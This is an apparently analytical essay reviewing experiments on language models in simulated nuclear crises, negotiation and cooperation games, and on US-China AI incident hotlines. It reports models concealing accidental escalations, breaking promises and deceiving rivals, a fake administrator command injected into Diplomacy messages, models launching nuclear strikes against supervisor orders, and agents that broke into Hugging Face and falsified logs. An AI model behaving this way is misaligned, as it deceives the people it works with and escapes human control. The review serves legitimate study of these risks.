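A move at the nuclear steps could accidentally end up one to three steps higher than the model had chosen. The risk was 5% if the model had rated the danger of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. Only the side that made the move learned that it was an accident, much as A would if a fault made its drone hit the survey ship.

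Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that a move had been unintended, though the prompts invited the models to consider doing so. Some tried to exploit the confusion instead. After one accident, Gemini reasoned that its rival now overestimated its recklessness, and that it could use this to secure the territory it had gained. After another, Claude expressed concern that the accident might have revealed that it was reluctant to escalate deliberately.

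The models in these games could have given their rivals explanations but never did, so the games don't show whether a rival would have believed one.

Staying silent about an accidental escalation may have been the best policy under these rules. The accident usually gained the model territory, and admitting to it could only have put that gain at risk. The admission would also have been weak evidence, since a model that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing. A model could have made its explanation more convincing by pulling back on the next turn and giving up ground, which a deliberate attacker would be less willing to do.

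The rivals interpreted the accidents as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote of its opponent's "consistent escalation bias". Payne compares this to the human tendency to blame other people's behaviour on their character instead of their circumstances. But the game encouraged this interpretation, because under its rules a large accident would have gone into the rival's long-term record under "significant past deceptions", with no hint that it might have been a mistake.

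The rivals should probably have been less sure that such moves were deliberate. By Payne's reported rates, actions went at least 50 points beyond the signal about 105 times. His record of actions seems to include accidents, since it lists GPT-5.2's last move in the game against Gemini as 1,000 instead of the 725 the model chose. As many as 46 of those 105 cases could therefore have been accidents. If so, a model that saw a nuclear move exceed its signal had good reason to suspect a mistake, and Payne's figures overstate how deceptive the models were.

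*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* adds that accidents always made moves more violent, whereas real orders can also fail by doing too little. The two worst accidents ended their games at once, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain them. Payne says clearly that GPT-5.2 didn't choose either of these all-out attacks, but he also writes that it "proved willing" to go that far, which doesn't follow.

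### Did the prompts produce the results?

Some of the prompts came close to recommending nuclear weapons. According to the prompt for the crisis over a feared first strike, success required "decisive nuclear action". According to the one about a threatened government, all options had to be considered. Commenters in a Hacker News discussion, nick238's *Shall we play a game?*, quoted another line from the program's code: nuclear options "could be important strategic tools when vital interests are at stake".

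Payne anticipates the objection that his Cold War setting steered the models. He replies that a familiar setting lets them draw on what they know, that each model played both states and kept its own style in either role, and that the three behaved very differently when given the same descriptions. This shows that the prompts didn't dictate every move, but the same wording could still have made all three models more aggressive without removing the differences between them. He could have tested this by removing the suggestive sentences and running the games again.

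Another critique, *Did Kenneth Payne's nuclear AI study fuel a credibility crisis for Anthropic?*, points out that no humans played the games. Without them, the results can't support Payne's suggestion that the models lack people's fear of nuclear war. Humans playing for territory might also use nuclear weapons in a game where nobody can die. Payne says such simulations are useful only once researchers have compared the models with people. He also acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all his findings and that newer models might behave differently. Developers have since replaced all three models he tested.

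The lack of real stakes in a simulation matters less for a model than for a human player, because an AI adviser in a real crisis would also work from a written description and wouldn't die in the war. But it might respond differently to thousands of pages of real intelligence than to a short scenario about President Alpha and Premier Beta.

Some evidence suggests that a more realistic setting changes the results. Leo Keay, writing for RUSI, ran hundreds of simulations of a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a wider war in 2035, and gave the model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames. Sides tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and usually kept their use limited. The most common endings were stalemates, pauses and hard bargaining. Payne's scoring didn't allow these endings because it always produced a winner. Keay says that exercises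 with human players showed similar patterns, but he had already given the model lessons from wargames, which weakens this support.

### Asking the same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) left out the back-and-forth of a crisis so that they could collect a much larger sample. Experts wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control, the spread of nuclear weapons, or whether a state should build its own. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences. They put each prompt to eight models five times, with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

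Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Threats were much more common. Nuclear threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference in results. Repeated decisions explain part of it. If each decision in one of Payne's games had a 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it at least once. The rest must come from the setting, such as the territory rule, the pressure of the story and the rival's own escalation. An official trying to predict how GPT-5.2 would behave in a crisis could be reassured or alarmed, depending on which study they read.

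The same model often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24% of them, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek was the least consistent, with full agreement on 25% of prompts and mixed nuclear and non-nuclear advice on 42%. This limits what American analysts could learn by rehearsing a crisis on their own copy of a DeepSeek model. They would learn very little from one run. With hundreds of runs, they might be able to estimate how likely each response was, but the real system could still give any of those answers in an actual crisis.

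Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation prompts, giving the same answer all five times on 72% of them, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

In otherwise identical situations, nuclear options made up 31% of the advice to North Korea, 20% of the advice to Pakistan and 10% of the advice to the United States, averaged over the models. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early. But a model that makes the same assumptions when it forecasts a rival's behaviour could expect an attack from North Korea on evidence that it would consider harmless from another country.

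Jensen and colleagues also tested some of the pressure that Payne's critics worried about. They added a sentence saying that the state's survival was in danger and another that raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. Nuclear answers rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. The two leading sentences therefore seem unlikely to account for most of what happened in Payne's games. Other features of a prompt can also matter. Touchent, cited by Jensen and colleagues, found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

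A multiple-choice test also leaves out most of what diplomats do. The models couldn't ask for more information, send a private message or offer a conditional deal. In a smaller test, Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" and asked the models what they would do instead. On arms control, the models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed some form of conditional cooperation. This makes the lack of concessions in Payne's games look less like a fixed trait, because models that could only escalate, hold or retreat may well offer a bargain when the format allows one.

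### Older models, and how people played the same crisis

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compares language models with people, which Payne's study does not. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts advised an American president in a fictional crisis near the Taiwan Strait. Chinese militia boats were close to an American aircraft carrier, and the teams had to decide how to use a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and killed some of the Chinese crew, and the teams planned what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams in the same crisis.

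The models behaved less wildly than those in the headlines about Payne's study, but they were not a good substitute for the experts. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than the experts to let the AI weapon select targets. GPT-3.5, the oldest of the three, was more confrontational than the other two and more willing to fire on the boats.

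The experts' choices after the misfire depended on whether China seemed to want to escalate or to keep things as they were. Earlier information about the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. This suggests that after an accident, people may pay more attention to the rival's behavior than to technical details about the weapon. But the experts played the side that had caused the accident, so the game didn't test whether the victims would accept an explanation.

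The models in this study were also poor at representing particular people. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, and their discussions were unrealistically polite. Payne's models did better, forming distinct and mostly accurate views of their opponents from their actions. Recognising a pattern in a rival's moves may be easier than acting out a personality from a description.

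*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment with no human participants. In each run, one model controlled eight invented nations that interacted for 14 simulated days. Each nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear strikes. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, an untuned version of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five escalated at times, often suddenly, and tended to get into arms races. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Some runs began with an invasion or a cyberattack, but most of the models also escalated in runs that began with no conflict.

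Those models are now very old, but *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a 2025 follow-up that found similar behaviour in 12 later models, including some that reasoned at length before answering. In some simulations the models launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. The newer work differs mainly in showing how much the models' behaviour depends on the set-up. The same model can look cautious when asked a single question but reckless in a long contest for territory.

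Rivera and colleagues warned that their prompts probably affected the results, though they expected real military systems to receive similar information about a nation's goals and history. The simulated nations could also send each other private messages on every turn, and they still escalated. There were no comparable games without messaging, so the messages may have reduced or increased escalation.

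## What changes when the models can send each other messages

To test premise 5, that a direct channel would lower the risk, researchers need to run the same game with and without messages. Chupilkin (2026) did this in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, using GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. In each period, two copies of one model chose either to attack or to do nothing. The game ended at the first attack or after ten periods, but the models were not told how many periods there would be.

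The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. Attacking a passive rival was best, followed by mutual restraint, then mutual attack, and doing nothing while the rival attacked was worst. In a single period, attacking is the better choice whatever the rival does, as with Fearon's gunslingers. Restraint makes sense only if peace might last. If the four outcomes were worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in each period, an immediate attack would bring at most 3, but two periods of peace would bring 4. The prompt didn't specify whether the values added up across periods, and a model that assumed they didn't had good reason to attack at once.

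Chupilkin ran each model 20 times in each of four conditions, 320 games in all. In one condition, both sides could write public messages in a shared log. Another added a third player, and another told the models that there would be exactly ten periods. The table shows how many games ended in war. The figures for each model are calculated from the totals he gives with one model left out.

| | No messages | Public messages | Three players | Known end |
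|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 30% | 95% | 100% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| **All four** | **65%** | **42.5%** | **81.3%** | **100%** |

Knowing which period was the last made even Sonnet attack every time. In the last period there is no future peace to protect, so both sides should attack. If both will attack in the tenth period, neither has a reason to wait in the ninth, and the same argument applies to each earlier period back to the first. Several models spelled out this reasoning, and 60 of the 80 wars in this condition began in the first period.

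GPT-5 argued for attacking or striking first in 48.6% of its messages and proposed rules in another 29.2%, such as having to announce "ATTACK NEXT ROUND" before ending the peace. Sonnet wrote most often about trust and partnership, and Gemini about shared long-term gains. GPT-5 Mini kept pledging to do nothing and asking its rival to do the same. These shares give peaceful games too much weight, because a game with war in the first period produced two messages and one with ten periods of peace produced 20. Most of GPT-5's proposed rules probably came from its two peaceful games.

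### The drop came before anyone could read a message

Each side could read the other's messages only from the second period onwards, a delay much like the one on signals in Payne's games. But nearly all the wars began in the first period, 51 of 52 without messages and 33 of 34 with them. The drop of 18 wars came entirely in that period, before the models had read anything from their rivals, so reading messages did not cause it.

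There was also almost no war for the messages to prevent after the first period. Without messages, 29 games got past that period and one of them ended in war. With messages, 47 did and one ended in war. The experiment therefore can't show whether reading a rival's messages reduces conflict.

The drop is so large that it is unlikely to be an accident, so something else about the communication games must have mattered. The models may have expected messages to help keep the peace from the second period on. That would give them more to gain from surviving the first period, and each may have expected its rival to see this too. Or the instructions about messages may have made the game seem more cooperative. The models may also have misunderstood the timing and thought the rival would read their message before acting. GPT-5 Mini's usual pledge fits this explanation, because it was about what it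 would do "this period". Chupilkin prints the prompt for the baseline games but not for the communication games, so readers can't check how clearly the instructions explained the delay.

Having to write a message is a less likely cause, because the models filled in a message field in every condition, after stating their action. The rival saw the message only in the communication games.

Chupilkin attributes the drop in war to signalling and reciprocity. He also gives an example of talk failing, a GPT-5 game in which one side responded to a peaceful proposal by announcing that it was attacking now. But if that war began in the first period, as nearly all did, the attacker hadn't seen the proposal and wasn't responding to it. He could test whether the messages themselves matter by telling the models about the channel and then never delivering any. If war still fell to 42.5%, the expectation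 of talking or the wording of the prompt would be enough to explain the drop. The expectation alone might help A and B, but a telephone line between their presidents could also create it.

The remaining wars were mostly one-sided. Mutual attacks fell from 27 to 7, while attacks on a passive rival rose from 25 to 27. The number of players that attacked fell by almost half, from 79 to 41, but the number of wars fell by only about a third, because one attacker is enough to start a war. If the same happened between states, a channel would do more to stop wars in which both sides strike out of fear than to protect a restrained state from a rival that attacks.

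### Messages that arrive in time

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) avoided the timing problem by showing each side the other's message before either acted. They ran 19,200 matches of ten rounds between copies of four small models. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by betraying the other, to one where cooperating is always best. Some prompts presented the game as international relations. Messages raised the share of rounds with mutual cooperation by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game.

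This is better evidence for premise 5 than Chupilkin's experiment, but some of the gain probably came from making the models switch less often between cooperating and defecting. Without messages, two of the four models switched nearly every round, even when cooperating was always best. Across all four, messages cut the rate of switching from 63.8% to 18.9%. These models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and stronger models may not switch like this even without messages.

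Messages had their largest effect in a stag hunt, a game with the same incentives as the security dilemma. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play one together. None cooperated without messages, but when each could first send a single word, they cooperated 96.7% of the time. This fits Fearon's expectation that communication would easily solve this kind of game.

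The same study also tested a game in which the players' interests conflict. Four players could put tokens into a pool, which grew by a factor of 1.6 before they shared it equally, and they could pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut the average payoff from 184 to 128, because others exploited and punished players who announced that they would cooperate. When the pool quadrupled instead, messages raised contributions to 100% and payoffs slightly, from 458 to 480. But with four players, each token put into that pool returned a full token to its contributor, so players lost nothing by contributing.

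*The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar game with five players and no punishment. Players contributed something in 59% of decisions without messages, 70% with private messages and 92% with public ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash contributed less often with private messages (31.5%) than without messages (55.5%), but this may be noise, since it contributed 96% of the time in what looks like the same no-message set-up elsewhere in the study. Each set-up had only five runs. If the difference between public and private messages is real, it matters mainly when allies or other states are watching, since a message between two players alone has no other audience.

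More communication can also reduce cooperation, even without private dealing. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) reports that messages in ordinary language made Mistral Large less cooperative in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

### Lies and broken promises

None of the messages in these games bound the sender. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that nine models broke a public promise in 56.6% of one-off scenarios, usually without mentioning in their reasoning that they were doing so. The researchers had assigned the promises, so this figure may exaggerate how readily models break promises they make themselves. When a model could gain by breaking a promise, it did so 73% of the time if the group would not be hurt, but only 38% of the time if the gain came at the group's expense.

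In a later experiment, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick write their own promises. Groups of five played six games for ten rounds each. Before every round, the models made a private plan, then publicly announced what they would do. The share of announcements they broke ranged from zero for Claude in a game about shared effort to 98.6% for Llama in a game about avoiding a crowded bar. Where lying was most common, over 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the model's private plan.

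In one of the games, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. Each earns 3 if all order the cheap dish and 2 if all order the expensive one, but an individual always earns more by ordering the expensive dish. Llama seemed to treat the others' announcements as commitments, whereas GPT and Claude did not. A single Llama among four Claudes earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for each Claude, and the gap did not close within ten rounds. This exploitation was possible because the models could message each other directly.

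When one Claude joined four GPTs, both models at first announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, they were all truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5. Talking had made them honest, but they still didn't cooperate, so each earned 2 instead of 3. A's and B's systems could likewise describe their plans to each other accurately and still plan to fight.

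Broken promises can also be harmless. Groups of five Llama models nearly always announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, which left all of them better off. How often a model breaks its promises is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous it would be in a crisis.

### Diplomacy and other games of conquest

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players lead the European powers of the early twentieth century. They negotiate freely and then reveal their moves at the same time. Meta's Cicero reached human-level play in 2022 by combining a small language model with a separate planning system. A later analysis attributed its success more to strategy than to communication.

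General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) tracked the promises of four models and judged that the share they broke ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. All four broke promises to stay neutral much less often than promises to join an attack or support another player's units. Some promises may have been broken through incompetence, since the researchers counted a failure to act as a broken promise and the game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

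OpenAI's o3 and Kimi K2 also played with and without negotiation, each as France in 20 games per condition. Without negotiation, o3 outscored Kimi K2 by 3.1 points, but when players could talk, its lead was only 0.65. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 made friends and then hesitated to take their territory. If so, negotiation restrained the stronger player, which is roughly what someone trying to prevent war would want. But *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that an earlier OpenAI model, o1, also did worse in Diplomacy with negotiation, and suggests that the volume of messages overwhelmed it. The same could be true of o3, and its lower score doesn't show which explanation is right.

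Another experiment showed a danger specific to machines. Duffy and colleagues gave one player a fake administrator's command to insert in its messages, telling the recipient to obey. The command won players over about as often as the best ordinary argument, but shifted their allegiance by more than twice as much. The recipient was always Mistral Small, a weak model, and stronger models may resist. A human carrying messages between A's system and B's would probably notice such a command and remove it, but that check is lost when the systems message each other directly.

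*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler four-player conquest game with private negotiations. Models kept about 70% of their agreements and human players about 65%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers judged from the models' private reasoning that the models deceived the other side in 20% of negotiations. Models won 22.2% of their games normally, 12.3% when they alone could not negotiate, and 32.7% when the prompt encouraged them to deceive. Negotiation clearly helped the players who could use it, but these results don't show that it made the game less violent. The higher win rate with deception also suggests that a principal who wants to win has a reason to tell its system to lie.

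### When talk and full information have different effects

Experiments on trade come closer to Fearon's idea of war as a failed bargain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one game, two copies of a model traded goods they valued differently. Lengthening the conversation from two messages to twelve raised the share of possible gains that copies of GPT-5.1 achieved by 30.6 percentage points when each knew only its own values, but by only 2.8 points when each also knew the other's. Talking partly made up for missing information, as we would expect from premise 5.

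Full information had less consistent effects. When a buyer and a seller bargained over a price in up to six messages, telling each side the other's exact limit raised Grok 4.7's rate of agreement from 80% to 100%, but the deals became very lopsided. The bargaining model of the strait predicts a similar result when A knows B's strength. In auctions, full disclosure led buyers to offer too little and sellers to ask too much. With it, Claude Opus 5.5 realised 64% of the possible gains, compared with 95% when it was told only how the traders ranked. Unlike the ideal players in Fearon's model, real systems with full information may still demand too much and miss a deal.

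Erdogan and colleagues also tried a mediator that proposed trades to maximise the total gain, which either side could refuse. With full information, the mediator got close to the best possible result. Direct negotiation on the same problems worked better when the sides knew less about each other. This supports Hörner and colleagues' case for mediators who keep secrets, but not for ordinary go-betweens such as A's analyst.

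### The missing comparison with human relays

Most of these experiments compare direct messages with silence, but officials from A and B already carry information between the systems. Testing premise 5 therefore requires comparing direct messages with messages relayed by humans, which no published experiment appears to have done. If human relays already provide most of the benefit, a direct channel would add much less than the gap between 65% and 42.5%, even if that gap had a sounder explanation.

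Several studies sound relevant, but none has a human carrying messages between AI systems. In *CoopEval* (2026), the "mediator" makes moves for the players. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) puts a model between two humans, and in *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) people play against an AI system. The prompt in *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) tells two models that a user will pass on their messages without reading or changing them, but there is no such user. The wording is a workaround for software that expects a model to talk to a user. It also shows that a human who forwarded every message instantly and unchanged would give the models the same text as a direct channel. Any difference must come from what people delay, alter, withhold or add.

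Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026), in *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, found that models began to exploit a partner's slow responses without being told to. Cooperation fell as the delay grew, but recovered when the delay became very long, because there were fewer cycles of exploitation. A very slow human relay might therefore be safer than a moderately slow one. However, the models were playing a prisoner's dilemma, where nothing like a missile alert forces a decision before the other side replies.

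In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) studied distortion by reversing some players' choices in group stag hunts. The other players became less willing to cooperate as the reversals increased. But the reversals changed what players actually did as well as what others heard about it, whereas a bad translator changes only the report. The change in actions caused most of the fall in successful cooperation. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) and *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) isolate the effect of passing information along chains of models, but no model in those chains has a reason to lie.

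A proper test would run the same crisis game in at least four ways: with no messages, with direct messages, with a person who forwards messages word for word after a delay, and with an official from one side who can rewrite or withhold them. It would need many more games than Chupilkin ran. With 80 games per condition, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about 22 percentage points or more in the rate of war. Detecting a ten-point difference would take roughly 390 games per condition. If each game lasted ten periods with two messages in each, people would have to relay about 7,800 messages for each of the two human-relay conditions.

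## Hotlines and incident notices run by humans

Governments have run crisis lines for more than sixty years. On every line whose workings are public, one person writes the message and another decides what to do about it, although machines may encrypt and transmit it.

Some equipment does send messages across borders without human involvement. Most large merchant ships automatically broadcast their identity, position and speed, and a rival's computers can read these broadcasts directly. But the broadcasts don't include the reason for a ship's movements, and navies often turn them off on warships.

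### The hotline of 1963

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, one long letter from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy in full. Khrushchev later announced his final concession over the radio because that was quicker. The Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, recalled praying that he would "not stop to chat on the way with some girl" (quoted in Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*).

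In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct link. It was a pair of teleprinters, machines that type out messages sent by wire, not the red telephone many people imagine. Each side wrote in its own language and the other side translated. Writing was slower than talking, but it gave leaders time to think. The link delivered messages faster, but people still drafted, translated and interpreted them, so most of the ways people can distort or misread a message remained.

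President Johnson used the link in the Six-Day War of 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, he told Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene only to investigate. A never received such an explanation about B's aircraft. Johnson's explanation was also fairly easy to believe, because the Soviets could watch where the planes went. The link did less good in 1979, when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told President Carter that the Afghan government had invited the troops, and Carter said publicly that this was untrue.

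In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other about accidents with nuclear weapons and to give advance notice of planned missile launches. Ruhl proposes a similar agreement for AI, in which the United States and China would announce major training runs and the deployment of new AI-enabled military systems. He admits that it is hard to judge how well hotlines work, since most crisis messages are secret and nobody can know how past crises would have gone without hotlines.

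### What the United States and China have agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the American record of 16 November, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). China raised AI again when President Trump met Xi in South Korea in October 2025, but CNAS (2026) reported that no talks followed. The South China Morning Post (2026) reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a formal government dialogue.

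The incident channel resulted from Xi's visit to Washington in September. The weekend before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York, and American officials proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. On 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. In its own account, China still used the term "AI" and said that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control".

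Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what the two sides would tell each other. The Bulgarian outlet Fakti.bg added in *САЩ и Китай създават гореща линия за инциденти с ИИ* (2026; roughly, "The US and China are creating a hotline for AI incidents") that the announcement named no institutions or procedures. The channel could therefore include an automated part in principle, but officials have only described one government alerting another.

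The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported a speech Bessent gave in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents.

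Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes a third version from the same interview: "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". VOA reported that none of this appeared in the written statements that followed the talks. The joint declaration that Trump and Xi issued with Vladimir Putin that day reaffirmed only that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one.

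These wordings would have quite different effects.

| What happens | 2024 wording on nuclear use | "Any military decisions" | "No major military operation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A president orders a nuclear strike that an AI system recommended | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| An AI system launches a nuclear weapon by itself | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| A cyber defence program attacks a rival's network by itself | Doesn't apply | Forbids | Depends on what "major" means |
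| A patrol drone fires on a ship by itself | Doesn't apply | Forbids | Probably permits |

The dispute over the strait began with something like the last case, where the choice of wording matters most. None of the wordings covers bad advice from an AI system, so A's leaders could act on their system's misjudgment of B without breaking the rule under any of them.

Contacts have continued since the summit. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the Chinese and US presidents agreed in Shenzhen to draw up an action plan for strategic stability and were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

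### AI agents that broke into other people's systems

During a safety exercise in 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They then falsified logs to hide the break-in, VOA reported, citing Reuters. In June an OpenAI agent also breached an Australian government portal for health data. That breach became public about three months later, on the second day of Xi's visit to Washington. The delay doesn't show when Australian officials learned of the breach or who told them.

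*US v China* (The Straits Times, 2026) says that the Australian case raised, for the first time, the prospect of hostile acts by AI without a political decision behind them. To the victim, such a breach can look much like espionage. Intelligence services also steal government data and hide their tracks, and an investigator who finds false logs would normally infer that someone was deliberately concealing something. The technical evidence may lead to an American company without showing whether anyone in the American government knew. Australia is a close American ally, which must have made an innocent explanation easier to accept. A Chinese ministry that found the same agent in its files during a crisis over Taiwan would have less reason to accept one.

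An incident channel could help, but its value depends heavily on when the notice arrives. Suppose half of the intrusions that reach B from A's country are accidents and half are attacks. If A says "accident" whenever B catches an intruder, B learns nothing, because an attacker would say the same. A warning that arrives before B has noticed the intrusion is more convincing, because it lets B shut the intruder out, which an attacker would want to avoid.

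Suppose that of 100 intrusions by A, 50 are accidents and 50 are attacks, and that A sends an early warning after 30 of the accidents but only 3 of the attacks. An intrusion with a warning is an accident in 30 cases out of 33, or 91%. But an intrusion without a warning is an attack in 47 cases out of 67, or 70%, compared with 50% if there were no channel. A channel that works well can therefore make an unreported accident look more like an attack.

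A's government might fail to report an accident because it doesn't know what a private company's agents have been doing. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first have to require its big AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they notify each other. He thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. The Australian breach would not have triggered a notice, because the portal was in neither country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American policy institute, expected a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A similar breach of a Chinese health portal might not have met that threshold.

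### The proposals by Sisson and Jiang

The most developed plan for such incidents comes from unofficial talks that Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held since 2019. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published their recommendations in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

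Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit bans on AI deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. A government could use it to tell the other that an unusual operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

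Jiang also proposes a shared definition of "meaningful human control". Suppose A takes the phrase to mean that a person approves every target, and B takes it to mean that a person switched the system on. Both could sign the same agreement and believe they were keeping it. A would then see one of B's drones fire and assume that an officer had ordered it.

Agreeing on a definition will probably be slow. Brookings (2024) explained that the experts in the same talks wrote two glossaries of AI terms, one for each country, so that each team could see what the other meant. A country could also meet a definition only on paper. Sun Chenghao, another Chinese participant, warned in an earlier set of essays from the talks that in many systems the human's role amounts to a formality. The team with 72 seconds to review each of Maven's recommendations might satisfy a definition that required human approval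 but set no minimum time for it.

In the same essays, Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, proposed standard procedures for contact when an AI-enabled weapon does something unintended, and a shared list of the ways such systems fail. The list would give the person on the phone agreed terms for describing what happened. He also wanted both sides to promise never to use AI to fake messages on official channels, and to agree on ways to verify text and voices. AI can now imitate a general's voice, so officials may need to verify that a hotline call is real.

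Sun's essay comes closest to giving machines a role in a hotline. He wants crisis channels to include technical means of telling a system failure from a deliberate attack. This might mean sending a failed weapon's logs to the rival, whose computers could check them. But the side under suspicion would supply the logs, and the agents at Hugging Face showed that software can falsify them.

Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* explains why it is hard to decide which incidents deserve attention first. Risk is usually calculated as the probability of an event times its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability that AI will set off a crisis. Governments could instead count the scenarios they can foresee or start with the technologies closest to use, though both methods would miss surprises.

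### Would a call arrive in time?

Jiang worries about automated cyber defences that react to each other. Suppose A's program mistakes a harmless scan for an attack and disables a server in B's network. B's program retaliates 20 seconds later, and the two programs continue at that pace for 10 minutes, making 30 moves. A's duty officer takes 5 minutes to notice, 15 to establish that nobody ordered the first move and 10 to get permission to call. B's officer then takes another 10 minutes to understand the call and brief a superior.

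The explanation takes 40 minutes to reach someone who can act on it, and by then the exchange has been over for half an hour. A faster telephone line would make almost no difference, because most of the delay comes before anyone picks up the phone. Standing permission to send Jiang's third message, "still under investigation", would cut the total to 15 minutes, which is still too late to stop the programs.

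But the call could still prevent a war. After the exchange, B's leaders may take hours to decide whether to retaliate with something worse, such as an attack on A's power grid. A message that arrives after 40 minutes can inform that decision.

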